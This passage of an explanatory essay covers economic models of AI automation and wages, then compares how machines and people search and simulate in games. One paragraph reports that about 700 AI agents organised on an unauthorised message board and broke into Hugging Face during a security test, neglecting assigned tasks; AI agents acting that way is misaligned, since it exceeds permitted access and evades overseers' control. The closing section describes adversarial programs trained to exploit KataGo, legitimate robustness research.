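In the sum, 1 − p is the time people still need and p/s is the time the machines need, both as shares of the original time. If machines take over 80 hours of a 100-hour project and work ten times as fast as people, they need 8 hours. People still need 20, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast machines, it would take 20 hours, which is 5 times as fast as before.

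| Share of work automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Large gains come well before full automation. If very fast machines did 80 per cent of the work and people moved to the remaining fifth, output could grow about fivefold. At a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, that would take about 80 years.

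The last tasks matter most, however. With infinitely fast machines, going from 80 to 95 per cent automation raises the gain from 5 times to 20, and automating the final 5 per cent removes the limit. This suggests a threshold at full automation, a stricter condition than most definitions of AGI. The size of the jump still depends on how fast the machines are. If they work only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 5 per cent raises the gain from 6.9 times to 10.

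In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that economic growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Suppose everyone wants one haircut for every meal, and a meal and a haircut each take an hour of work. If machines start making meals for free, people can have both for one hour of work instead of two. Output doubles, but then it stops growing unless barbers get faster, and people spend all their money on haircuts. Farming similarly became far more productive and shrank to a small part of rich economies.

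Automation also does not have to produce a jump when machines keep taking over new tasks. Suppose infinitely fast machines take over half of the remaining work every ten years. The share left to people falls from a half to a quarter and then to an eighth, so the gain rises from 2 times to 4 and then to 8. The economy grows steadily at about 7 per cent a year, far faster than rich countries normally grow, but no single year stands out as the point of change.

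The bottleneck may also be physical. Better plans for a house save little money if the supply of builders and bricks stays the same, so extra intelligence could bring diminishing gains while physical work remains scarce. A machine could meet a purely cognitive definition of AGI without removing this bottleneck.

The formula treats the set of tasks as fixed, which is reasonable for a single project but not for an economy over several decades. When software becomes cheap, firms use more of it and look for ways to avoid whatever is still slow and expensive. That would make the gain in output larger than the formula suggests. New tasks for people would make it smaller, although they would be good for employment.

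### When machines can do all the work

The economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AGI lets machines do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Machines in this model can do all the work from the start, so reaching human level is not enough to transform the economy. People must also build enough computers to run the machines.

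Restrepo finds that wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If an hour of a lawyer's work takes computing power worth $2, nobody will pay her much more than $2. Workers' share of national income also falls towards zero, but this doesn't necessarily make them poorer. Suppose machines do 900 units of work a year, people do 100, and every unit earns the same. People receive 10 per cent of total income. If machines later do 99,900 units, people receive 0.1 per cent, but each person still earns as much as before. Whether workers are rich or poor depends on how much computing power it takes to replace them and what else that computing power could produce.

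### Ability at what price?

A machine as able as a worker changes little if it costs more for each task. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give an example with 100 tasks. A person produces 100 units an hour on every task. A machine produces 200 on half the tasks and only 10 on the others. If the machine costs $10 an hour to run, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will divide the work like this:

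| Hourly wage | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Below $5 | People do everything |
| $5 to $100 | Machines do the tasks they are better at, and people do the rest |
| Above $100 | Machines do everything |

Every row of the table describes the same machine. At low wages, firms don't use it even for tasks it does twice as fast as a person, and at very high wages they use it even for tasks that take it ten times as long. It could therefore transform one country's economy while firms in a poorer country ignored it. If the cost of running it fell from $10 to $1, every wage in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, so cheaper computing could change the economy even if machines became no more capable.

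The bottleneck formula works for costs as well as time if s is how many times cheaper the machines are than people. If a machine matches people exactly and costs the same, s is 1. The formula then gives a gain of 1, which means costs stay the same however much of the work the machine takes over.

Firms also have to pay people to check the machines' work. Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour and takes an hour to prepare a set of accounts. A machine can do it for $2, but she needs half an hour to check the result, so the total cost is $27. Even a free machine would save the firm only half. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so checking, rather than intelligence, will limit growth. They also worry that firms will skip the checks and sell work that only appears to be useful.

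Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, is the best-known sceptic about AI's economic effects. In an interview with Fortune, reported in Turkish in Dünya's *Nobel ödüllü Daron Acemoğlu'ndan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he said he expects only about 5 per cent of tasks to be profitable for firms to automate in the short term. He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.55 per cent over ten years. If those tasks make up 5 per cent of costs, his figures imply that firms will save about 11 per cent on them.

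Most of the pessimism comes from the 5 per cent estimate, which he calls "no more than a guesstimate" in BusinessToday's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. According to the bottleneck formula, productivity would rise by only 5.3 per cent if machines did 5 per cent of the work at no cost. If they did 30 per cent of it at half the cost, productivity would rise by about 18 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that machines can do more than 5 per cent of the work, but 5 per cent could still be the share that firms will find profitable to automate.

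Acemoglu also told Fortune that large productivity gains will be possible only with systems close to AGI, and that current language models are still far from replacing human reasoning. This is close to the view that human level is an economic threshold, though ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reports that he wants public debate to move away from AGI. These positions are consistent if he thinks AGI is distant, because governments would then do better to focus on the tools firms are buying now. But the bottleneck formula gives a reason to doubt that large gains require AGI. A system that did half of all work very cheaply would double productivity, even if it lacked many human abilities.

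### Machines against teams

Most comparisons set one machine against one person, but firms are usually teams. Imas and colleagues, including Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, modeled when teams of people would lose to machines. Their model distinguishes competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others, for instance by passing on information without losing the important details. More competence raises a firm's output by the same proportion whatever its size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before it becomes less productive.

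Their main example is an economy of 14 people:

| | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writers | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores for coding and writing, so a weakness in either lowers it. A coder working alone scores 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and so scores 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. The average person working alone scores 1.69, so a machine could be twice as competent as the average person and still be much less competent than a team.

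Pay in the model also depends on whom people work with. In units of the cost of running one copy of the machine, coders earn 1.49 each when they work only with other coders and 4.13 when they work with writers, although they are no better at coding. Coordinators would come last in any test of individuals and would earn 0.70 alone, but they earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone else more productive.

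The output of each worker in a firm of m people, whose average coordination is c, is

competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle part is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The last part is the cost of keeping everyone coordinated. When c is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain, so each firm has a best size:

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

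The best firm size is 6 people when coordination is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When coordination is above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call machines above this level supercooperative.

This is a real threshold, because a small improvement in coordination has very different effects on either side of it, but it is above human level. The best human coordinator in the example scores 0.97, so a machine that scored 0.98 would coordinate better than any person and still be below the threshold.

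The example has a large market, in which buyers take any amount at a fixed price before machines arrive, and a smaller one that soon fills up. Imas and colleagues then add machines of four kinds:

| | What the machines can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Match the average person in competence and coordination, but not the best person at every task | Everyone keeps a job. Pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers, and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators |
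| Supercompetent AI | Beat everyone at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1 | Everyone keeps a job. Coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordinate at above 1, but don't beat the best person at every task | One giant AI firm supplies the large market. Coders and writers keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligence | Beat everyone at everything and coordinate at above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market. Coders and writers keep their jobs, but the coordinators lose theirs |

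Coders and writers can keep their jobs alongside a superintelligence, as people did in the low-wage rows of the earlier table, because a slower worker is still worth hiring if her wage is low enough. But people will accept a wage that low only if they have no better alternative. Imas and colleagues also do not consider what happens when superintelligence improves further.

In the example, coders and writers have lost about 30 per cent of their pay by the time machines match the average person, but the fall begins earlier. Machines start to affect the large market once a team of copies can produce a unit of output for less than its price. Machines that coordinate as well as the average person can do this when they are about two-thirds as competent, or a third as competent if each copy costs half as much to run. The point at which pay begins to fall depends on the cost of computing as well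 as on ability, so there is no reason for it to coincide with human level.

### Gradual or sudden job losses

Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly in the model. To show this, Imas and colleagues raise the income people could get without joining a firm from 0.25 to 1, so that they leave sooner when pay falls. A firm where people and machines work together gradually replaces its specialists as the machines become more competent, going from the equivalent of about 4.6 specialists to none by the time the machines' competence reaches 3.3.

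But people who work in firms of their own keep their jobs only until AI firms can undercut them. With the machines' competence fixed at 4, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once when the machines' coordination reaches about 0.85, because teams of machines then become cheaper than teams of people. That level of coordination is better than the average person's and worse than the best person's, so the machines do not overtake a new group of people at that point.

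Pay can even rise before it falls. In another of the model's examples, people who are good at coordination earn more at first, because AI helps firms grow and larger firms need more coordination. They earn less once the machines themselves get better at coordination. An observer who saw pay rise as machines improved could wrongly conclude that the workers were safe.

Imas and colleagues say that these are not forecasts, and they call the formula for output a little "ad hoc". A coordination threshold requires only that output per worker keep rising as an AI firm grows, so other formulas could also produce one. Imas and colleagues also accept that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm from forming. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which abilities matter than for predicting when changes will happen.

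Researchers could look for this threshold by running one copy of a model, then ten, then a hundred, each with the same computing power, and checking whether output grows faster than the number of copies. Early experiments by the philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Imas and colleagues, suggest that machines are well below the threshold, since ten times as many agents produced only about three to five times as much. These results probably understate the value of large teams, because they also finish sooner.

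Agents sometimes coordinate better than their developers want. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, after organising themselves on an unauthorised message board. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about their test and neglected their assigned tasks. But the break-in also shows that hundreds of agents can pursue a shared aim without a manager, and that they sometimes gain access without permission.

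Posting on Substack as aleximas, Imas predicted that AI would probably affect wages before it affected market structure or employment.

### Jobs and pay so far

Existing research does not show a clear overall effect of AI on employment. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* reports on a London School of Economics review of 74 studies, whose estimates ranged from a fall of 20 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent. Acemoglu has warned that unemployment could triple within ten years if governments do nothing. From a starting rate of 4 per cent, that would be a rise of 8 points, which is more than the 5 per cent of jobs he expects AI to change over the same period, so the warning is better read as a worst case than as his forecast.

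Studies of particular groups are more informative. Imas and colleagues summarise several of them:

| Where researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Workers with access to chatbots | Very small changes in overall earnings and hours, with only 3 to 7 per cent of the time saved passing into pay |
| Junior workers in occupations exposed to AI | Employment 7.7 to 19 per cent lower, mainly because firms hired fewer people, and starting pay 4.2 per cent lower |
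| Senior workers in those occupations | Stable or rising employment and pay |
| Startups built around AI | 25 per cent fewer staff than other startups of the same age, and a smaller share of junior workers and managers |
| Online freelance platforms | Fewer jobs and lower earnings, with the remaining jobs becoming more complex |

A study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 19 per cent behind that of their peers. If AI caused these losses, an important economic change began while machines still lacked many human abilities. But the gap does not mean that AI eliminated 19 per cent of those jobs. Something else that affected the same occupations, such as the end of a hiring boom in software, could explain part of it.

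The results for junior workers also fit Imas's prediction poorly, because employment fell by more than starting pay. In the model, pay can fall until it is worth employing everyone, but actual firms may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The changes elsewhere are surprisingly small given how well machines already did in tests. On GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations, the best models of 2025 matched or beat experienced professionals on 48 to 71 per cent of self-contained tasks. In another set of tests, covering banking, consulting, law and medicine, models completed 67 per cent of single tasks but only 24 per cent of work with many steps. We should expect this if bottleneck tasks limit the gains. A model that drafts a contract well saves little time if a lawyer still has to find out what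 the client wants, negotiate with the other side and correct the draft.

According to BusinessToday, Acemoglu has said that AI isn't in the productivity statistics yet and that most firms using it aren't seeing real gains. The usual reply is that organisations change more slowly than technology, so weak effects so far prove little about what today's machines could do. The age of the evidence supports this reply, since the study of how much saved time translates into higher pay, for example, used data from before AI agents were widely used. But those who expect large effects can't explain every weak result this way unless they say how much time organisations need.

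Startups built around AI help test whether old routines are holding back productivity, because they have none to change. If one of them does the same work as an ordinary startup with 25 per cent fewer people, each person produces a third more. That would be a large gain for a new technology, but it is far below the fivefold gain possible under the bottleneck formula when very fast machines do 80 per cent of the work. Old routines are therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle. However, startups still deal with customers and regulators who haven't changed, and the figures may not yet reflect what the newest models can do.

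## How do machines search and simulate, and how do people solve the same problems?

Knowing how a machine gets its results helps us predict where else it will succeed. Board games are the best place to compare the methods of machines and people, because both face the same problem and researchers have studied both for decades.

### Searching a game tree

Search means generating many candidate moves, plans or proofs and keeping the best by some score. A traditional chess program generates every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply and so on, producing a branching tree of positions. At some depth it stops, scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. This method is called minimax. Suppose taking a pawn allows replies worth +3 and −5 to the program, while castling allows replies worth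 +1 and 0. The program castles, because the opponent's best reply would leave it with −5 after the capture but 0 after castling.

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a tree 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, has about 5 × 10^17 positions. Examining them all would have taken Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, more than 130 years. But a program can skip most of the tree. If it has already found that castling is worth at least 0, it can stop examining the capture as soon as it finds the reply worth −5. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice.

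Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In three minutes it could typically look about 12 moves ahead along every line that pruning had not ruled out. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two positions a second. At those speeds, Deep Blue would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, and a person would examine 360.

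But speed was not enough. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost to a strong player, Mike Valvo, who clearly looked further ahead than it did. So Campbell and colleagues made Deep Blue search forcing sequences much more deeply than other lines. In these sequences, a player has few reasonable replies. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, they decided that its search was good enough and spent most of their time improving how it scored positions, using over 8,000 features such as king safety. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 1997 result which change mattered more.

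### Guiding the search with a neural network

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, has no hand-written features. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. AlphaZero began by playing at random and learned chess from 44 million games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading traditional program. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

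AlphaZero can manage with fewer positions because the network directs it to promising ones. It builds its tree through repeated simulations, each with four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree.
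3. **Evaluation.** The network estimates the result from there and gives each possible move a probability.
4. **Backup.** The program uses the estimate to update the average value of every move that led to the position.

A slightly simplified version of the selection score is

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the move in the simulations so far, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
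- P is the probability the network gave the move before any search.
- N is the number of earlier simulations that chose a move from this position.
- n is the number of those simulations that chose this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours exploration.

Q favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula favours moves that looked promising to the network but that the program has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1.5, N is 35 and there are only two moves:

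| Move | Q | P | n | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √35/31 = 0.67 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.4 × √35/6 = 1.04 |

The program explores B, although A has the better average and the network initially rated A higher. An average from only five simulations could easily be wrong. If the next simulation gives B a value of 0.15, B's average falls to 0.40 and its score to 0.91, which is still higher than A's. If the average then stays at 0.40, the program will try B seven more times before it returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

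Averaging also makes AlphaZero less vulnerable to errors in its evaluations, because they tend to cancel out. Under minimax, one badly misjudged position can determine the choice of move. Search also improves the network, because training pushes the network's probabilities towards the moves that search favoured and its estimates towards the actual results of games. The improved network then makes the next search more accurate.

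Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" than Stockfish's. Like people, AlphaZero concentrates on a few good moves, but it examines 40,000 times as many positions a second as Schaeffer estimates a person can.

### Simulating a world without knowing its rules

AlphaZero had the rules of chess built in, so it could compute exactly where each move would lead. A robot in a kitchen has no equivalent rules for predicting what its actions will do. It would need to simulate in a broader sense, by learning a model of the world from experience and running it forward to see where an action leads.

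MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. It turns what it observes into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, the model predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward, such as points scored. MuZero then searches through these predicted states much as AlphaZero searches through chess positions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the hidden states don't have to describe the board or screen. The model is trained only to predict rewards, good moves and results accurately, so the hidden states can leave out anything that doesn't affect MuZero's plans.

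MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when it searched for about 100 times as long as it had in training. But on the Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its model of those games was less accurate. A longer search through an inaccurate model may find plans that do better in the model but no better in the real game.

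Learning the model also took a lot of experience. MuZero's best Atari results came from training on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play.

Some later systems use learned models mainly for practice. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game and by training on sequences of events that its own model had generated. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, generates a scene from a written description and updates it as the user moves around, but it could keep the scene consistent for only a few minutes. A scene that looks convincing may also be too inaccurate to use for planning.

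### Search in language models

Reasoning models search more loosely. In their written working, they may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers encourage this by rewarding the model in training when its final answer is correct. Unlike AlphaZero, the model usually has no stored tree and no separate formula for choosing what to explore, so it has to decide when to abandon an approach. The written working may not fully show how the model reached its answer.

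Developers can also ask a model for many separate answers and check each one. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. But the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct answer. Choosing the most common answer would fail if the model made one particular mistake more than 5 per cent of the time. AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system from 2022, generated up to a million programs for a problem, ran them on a few examples, and discarded the roughly 99 per cent that failed.

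Mathematics allows a stricter check because software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof-searching system starts with the statement it has to prove, and a neural network suggests steps that might simplify it. The checking software rejects any invalid step and shows what remains to be proved after a valid one. The system can search through possible steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, except that when a step splits the problem into several parts, the system has to prove all of them.

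DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants have nine hours for all six. A long search is worthwhile in mathematics because the proof-checking software rejects false proofs however many the system tries, whereas nobody has a comparable check for a business plan.

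### Strong chess without search

A machine can also play strong chess without searching when it chooses a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained the same general type of network as a language model to predict those estimates. The network plays by scoring each legal move and picking the highest-scoring one, without considering the opponent's replies.

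The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero did with search. It could not have memorised the answers, because only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. A network can therefore learn much of what search finds and use it without searching.

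The network still performed much worse than Stockfish, the program it learned from. It failed 4.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 0.2 per cent for Stockfish, and its online rating dropped to 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do, and that ratings against people and programs may not be comparable. The network also switched between plans in winning positions without finishing the game, because it rated several moves equally good and kept no record of its plan from one turn to the next. The researchers used Stockfish to help it finish such games, so its online results involved some search.

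They also held a tournament between programs:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, a similar program | 2418 | 2858 |
| The trained network and its teacher, Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 |

The difference in each row is more than 400 rating points, enough for the stronger player to score over 90 per cent in a long match. Search clearly helps AlphaZero and Leela, but it may not explain all of the difference in the last row, which compares two different programs.

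The network also depended on earlier search by Stockfish, whose estimates took about 24 years of computing time, spread over many machines. And a network might look ahead internally without building an explicit tree. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela's network represents moves that come later in the best line of play, even when it runs without search.

### How chess masters choose a move

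In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move. Grandmasters mentioned only a few dozen moves, about as many as weaker experts did, and looked hardly any further ahead. They differed mainly in that they considered better moves.

William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They tested only one person at each level. Later studies found that masters also have a small advantage with random positions, but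 confirmed their much larger advantage with real ones.

A chess master's pattern recognition may work somewhat like AlphaZero's network, by suggesting a few moves worth examining. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking further ahead. Researchers cannot precisely estimate how far ahead people plan in chess because the game is too complicated, and many laboratory tasks are so simple that nobody needs to plan far.

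Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a game of intermediate difficulty in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Players try to get four pieces in a row on a small board. The researchers fitted a computer model of planning to people's moves and found that people planned further ahead as they became more skilled. According to SciTechDaily, the improvement came from recognising patterns faster and more accurately. If so, better recognition helps people plan further ahead, since a player who rarely overlooks a threat can follow a line of play further before going wrong. De Groot may have found little difference in depth because even his weaker players were experts.

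Nobody can observe planning directly, so these depths are estimates that depend on the model used to make them. People also don't always plan as far ahead as they can. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that when people solved problems that involved collecting gems, they first planned about as far ahead as each problem required, from one step to eight.

### How people simulate

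People seem to run simulations too. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time they took increased steadily with the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning the object in their minds.

Peter Battaglia and colleagues (2013) showed people towers of blocks and asked whether they would fall. They compared the answers with a computer simulation that applied the laws of physics but randomly varied each block's starting position by a small amount. People's answers closely matched the results of a few such simulations. But simulation can't be the whole explanation. Later experiments found that people sometimes judge two physical events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, and counting the outcomes of simulations could never produce that answer.

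Games provide a more direct comparison with machines. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 121 games related to noughts and crosses, with different boards and rules. Before anyone had played, they asked 238 people how likely the first player was to win each game and how likely a draw was. They built a model that simulates a few complete games between novices. Each simulated player looks only one move ahead, favours moves that advance its own line or block its opponent's, and chooses with some randomness.

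| Model | Share of the variation in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|
| Imaginary novices who look one move ahead | 81% |
| Imaginary experts who look about five moves ahead | 65% |
| Deep tree search | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

The novice model predicted people's answers about as well as any model could, given how much people disagreed. It best matched the spread of answers when it simulated about six games per person. The deep tree search evaluated almost 10,000 times as many positions but explained people's answers less well, because it predicted how strong players would do, and the participants weren't imagining strong players. The participants' quick judgements were still quite good. In the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could calculate the result of perfect play, those results accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

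The study suggests that people can judge a new problem sensibly with very little computation, though all the games involved placing pieces on a grid. It does not prove that people imagine six games, because another process could produce similar judgements.

### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) attributes such differences to three limits that people can't easily escape: little time to learn, a fixed amount of brainpower, and no way to copy what they know into someone else's brain.

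A human life contains less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say aloud without stopping. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so human minds need good assumptions that let them learn from a few examples. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied some of these assumptions, which partly replace the extra data that developers use to train machines.

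Limited brainpower encourages people to divide problems into parts. Researchers have used computers to show that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and listing them all would take a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods can be explained in a short booklet and use subgoals such as completing one side. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't see what goal the moves served. A machine may choose a move only because it slightly improves the expected result many moves later.

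Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues likewise argue in *Less is More* (2025) that limits make human thinking more efficient. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, but the same short method works for any number of discs. The player moves everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its new peg, then puts the rest back on top.

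Machines also have limited computing power. Griffiths says that a system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal without subgoals, but no computer has nearly enough to do this from the start of a chess game. Even AlphaZero has to stop searching before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Developers can ease this limit by buying more computing power, which isn't possible for a human brain.

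The last of Griffiths's limits, communication, explains why people need teaching, writing and institutions. A chess master can't copy the patterns she knows into a pupil's brain, so she has to explain them and set exercises. AlphaZero, by contrast, generated games on 5,000 specialised processors at once, and a single network learned from all of them.

### Thinking fast and talking slowly

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, thinks this difficulty in communicating is the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence. He compares how fast each can compute with how fast it can communicate, and calls the ratio the embodiment factor:

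| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, in operations a second | 10 billion | 10^18 |
| Communicating, in bits a second | 1 billion | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10^16 |

If each operation produced one bit, the computer could report a second's work in ten seconds, while the person would need more than 300 million years. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine driving a car on bicycle wheels. People compensate for slow communication by working out what others know and want, so a small signal can convey a lot. In one of his examples, a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she realises he knows that her mother has died.

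These figures are very rough. The human computing rate is an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the brain's useful computation, and an operation is not the same thing as a bit. The computer is an ordinary desktop of the time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and is often connected to a network at 400 billion bits a second, so its factor is 2,500. But even if Lawrence's estimate for the brain were a million times too high, the human factor would be 10 billion, so his conclusion that people can share only a tiny fraction of what they compute still holds.

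Fast communication helps only if the receiver can use the information. Developers can copy everything one network has learned into another of the same design, but Ruoss and colleagues could not copy Stockfish's ability to evaluate chess positions into their network, which is a different kind of program. They had to train the network on 15 billion examples, and it still didn't learn everything Stockfish could do. AI agents built on language models usually communicate in writing, as people do, but the agents read and write much faster.

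## Is machine cognition different in kind from human cognition?

AlphaZero examines far more chess positions than a grandmaster, and a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. These may be differences only in quantity. A difference in kind is a difference in how a mind works that more speed, memory or training would not remove. If machines differ from people in that way, a machine that matches us on a test may have very different abilities from ours outside that test.

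### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) described information-processing systems at three levels: the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the method. For example, a shopkeeper can add 47 and 38 by adding the units and carrying the one, or by moving 2 from the 47 to the 38 and adding 45 and 40. These are different methods for the same problem. She can also use the first method on paper or on an abacus, which are different machinery for the same method.

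Brains and computers have different machinery, but we can infer little from that alone about what either can do. Griffiths thinks human intelligence has its own "flavor" because limits on time, brainpower and communication give people problems that machines don't have. But he also expects machines to learn more as we do when they face the same limits, for example when software has to adapt to a new user before she gives up on it. On that account, engineers could remove much of the difference by changing the limits machines work under.

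Differences in method matter most for judging machines because they help us predict mistakes. Suppose two children can answer multiplication questions up to 12 × 12, one from memory and the other by repeated addition. They get the same scores on those questions, but only the child who adds has a way to work out 13 × 17.

Whether two methods count as the same depends on how closely we describe them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes both human play at Go or chess and the play of programs like AlphaZero as a mixture of intuition and simulation. Described more closely, they differ, because a person imagines a few lines of play and the program searches thousands. Both descriptions are accurate, so to judge whether the two differ in kind, we have to look at where people and machines fail.

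### A loop that superhuman Go programs misjudge

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the free program KataGo is even stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could check which moves KataGo was likely to make. At first it won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers prevented this with a simple rule, the attacker found a better strategy. It lets KataGo build a large loop-shaped group and slowly surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate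 often collapses just one move before it loses the group.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games played | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and the attacker still wins most games, so more search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it.

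The attacker itself is bad at Go. *Human games*, a set of records on the project's website, shows that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. No single scale of ability can rank these players, because a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional.

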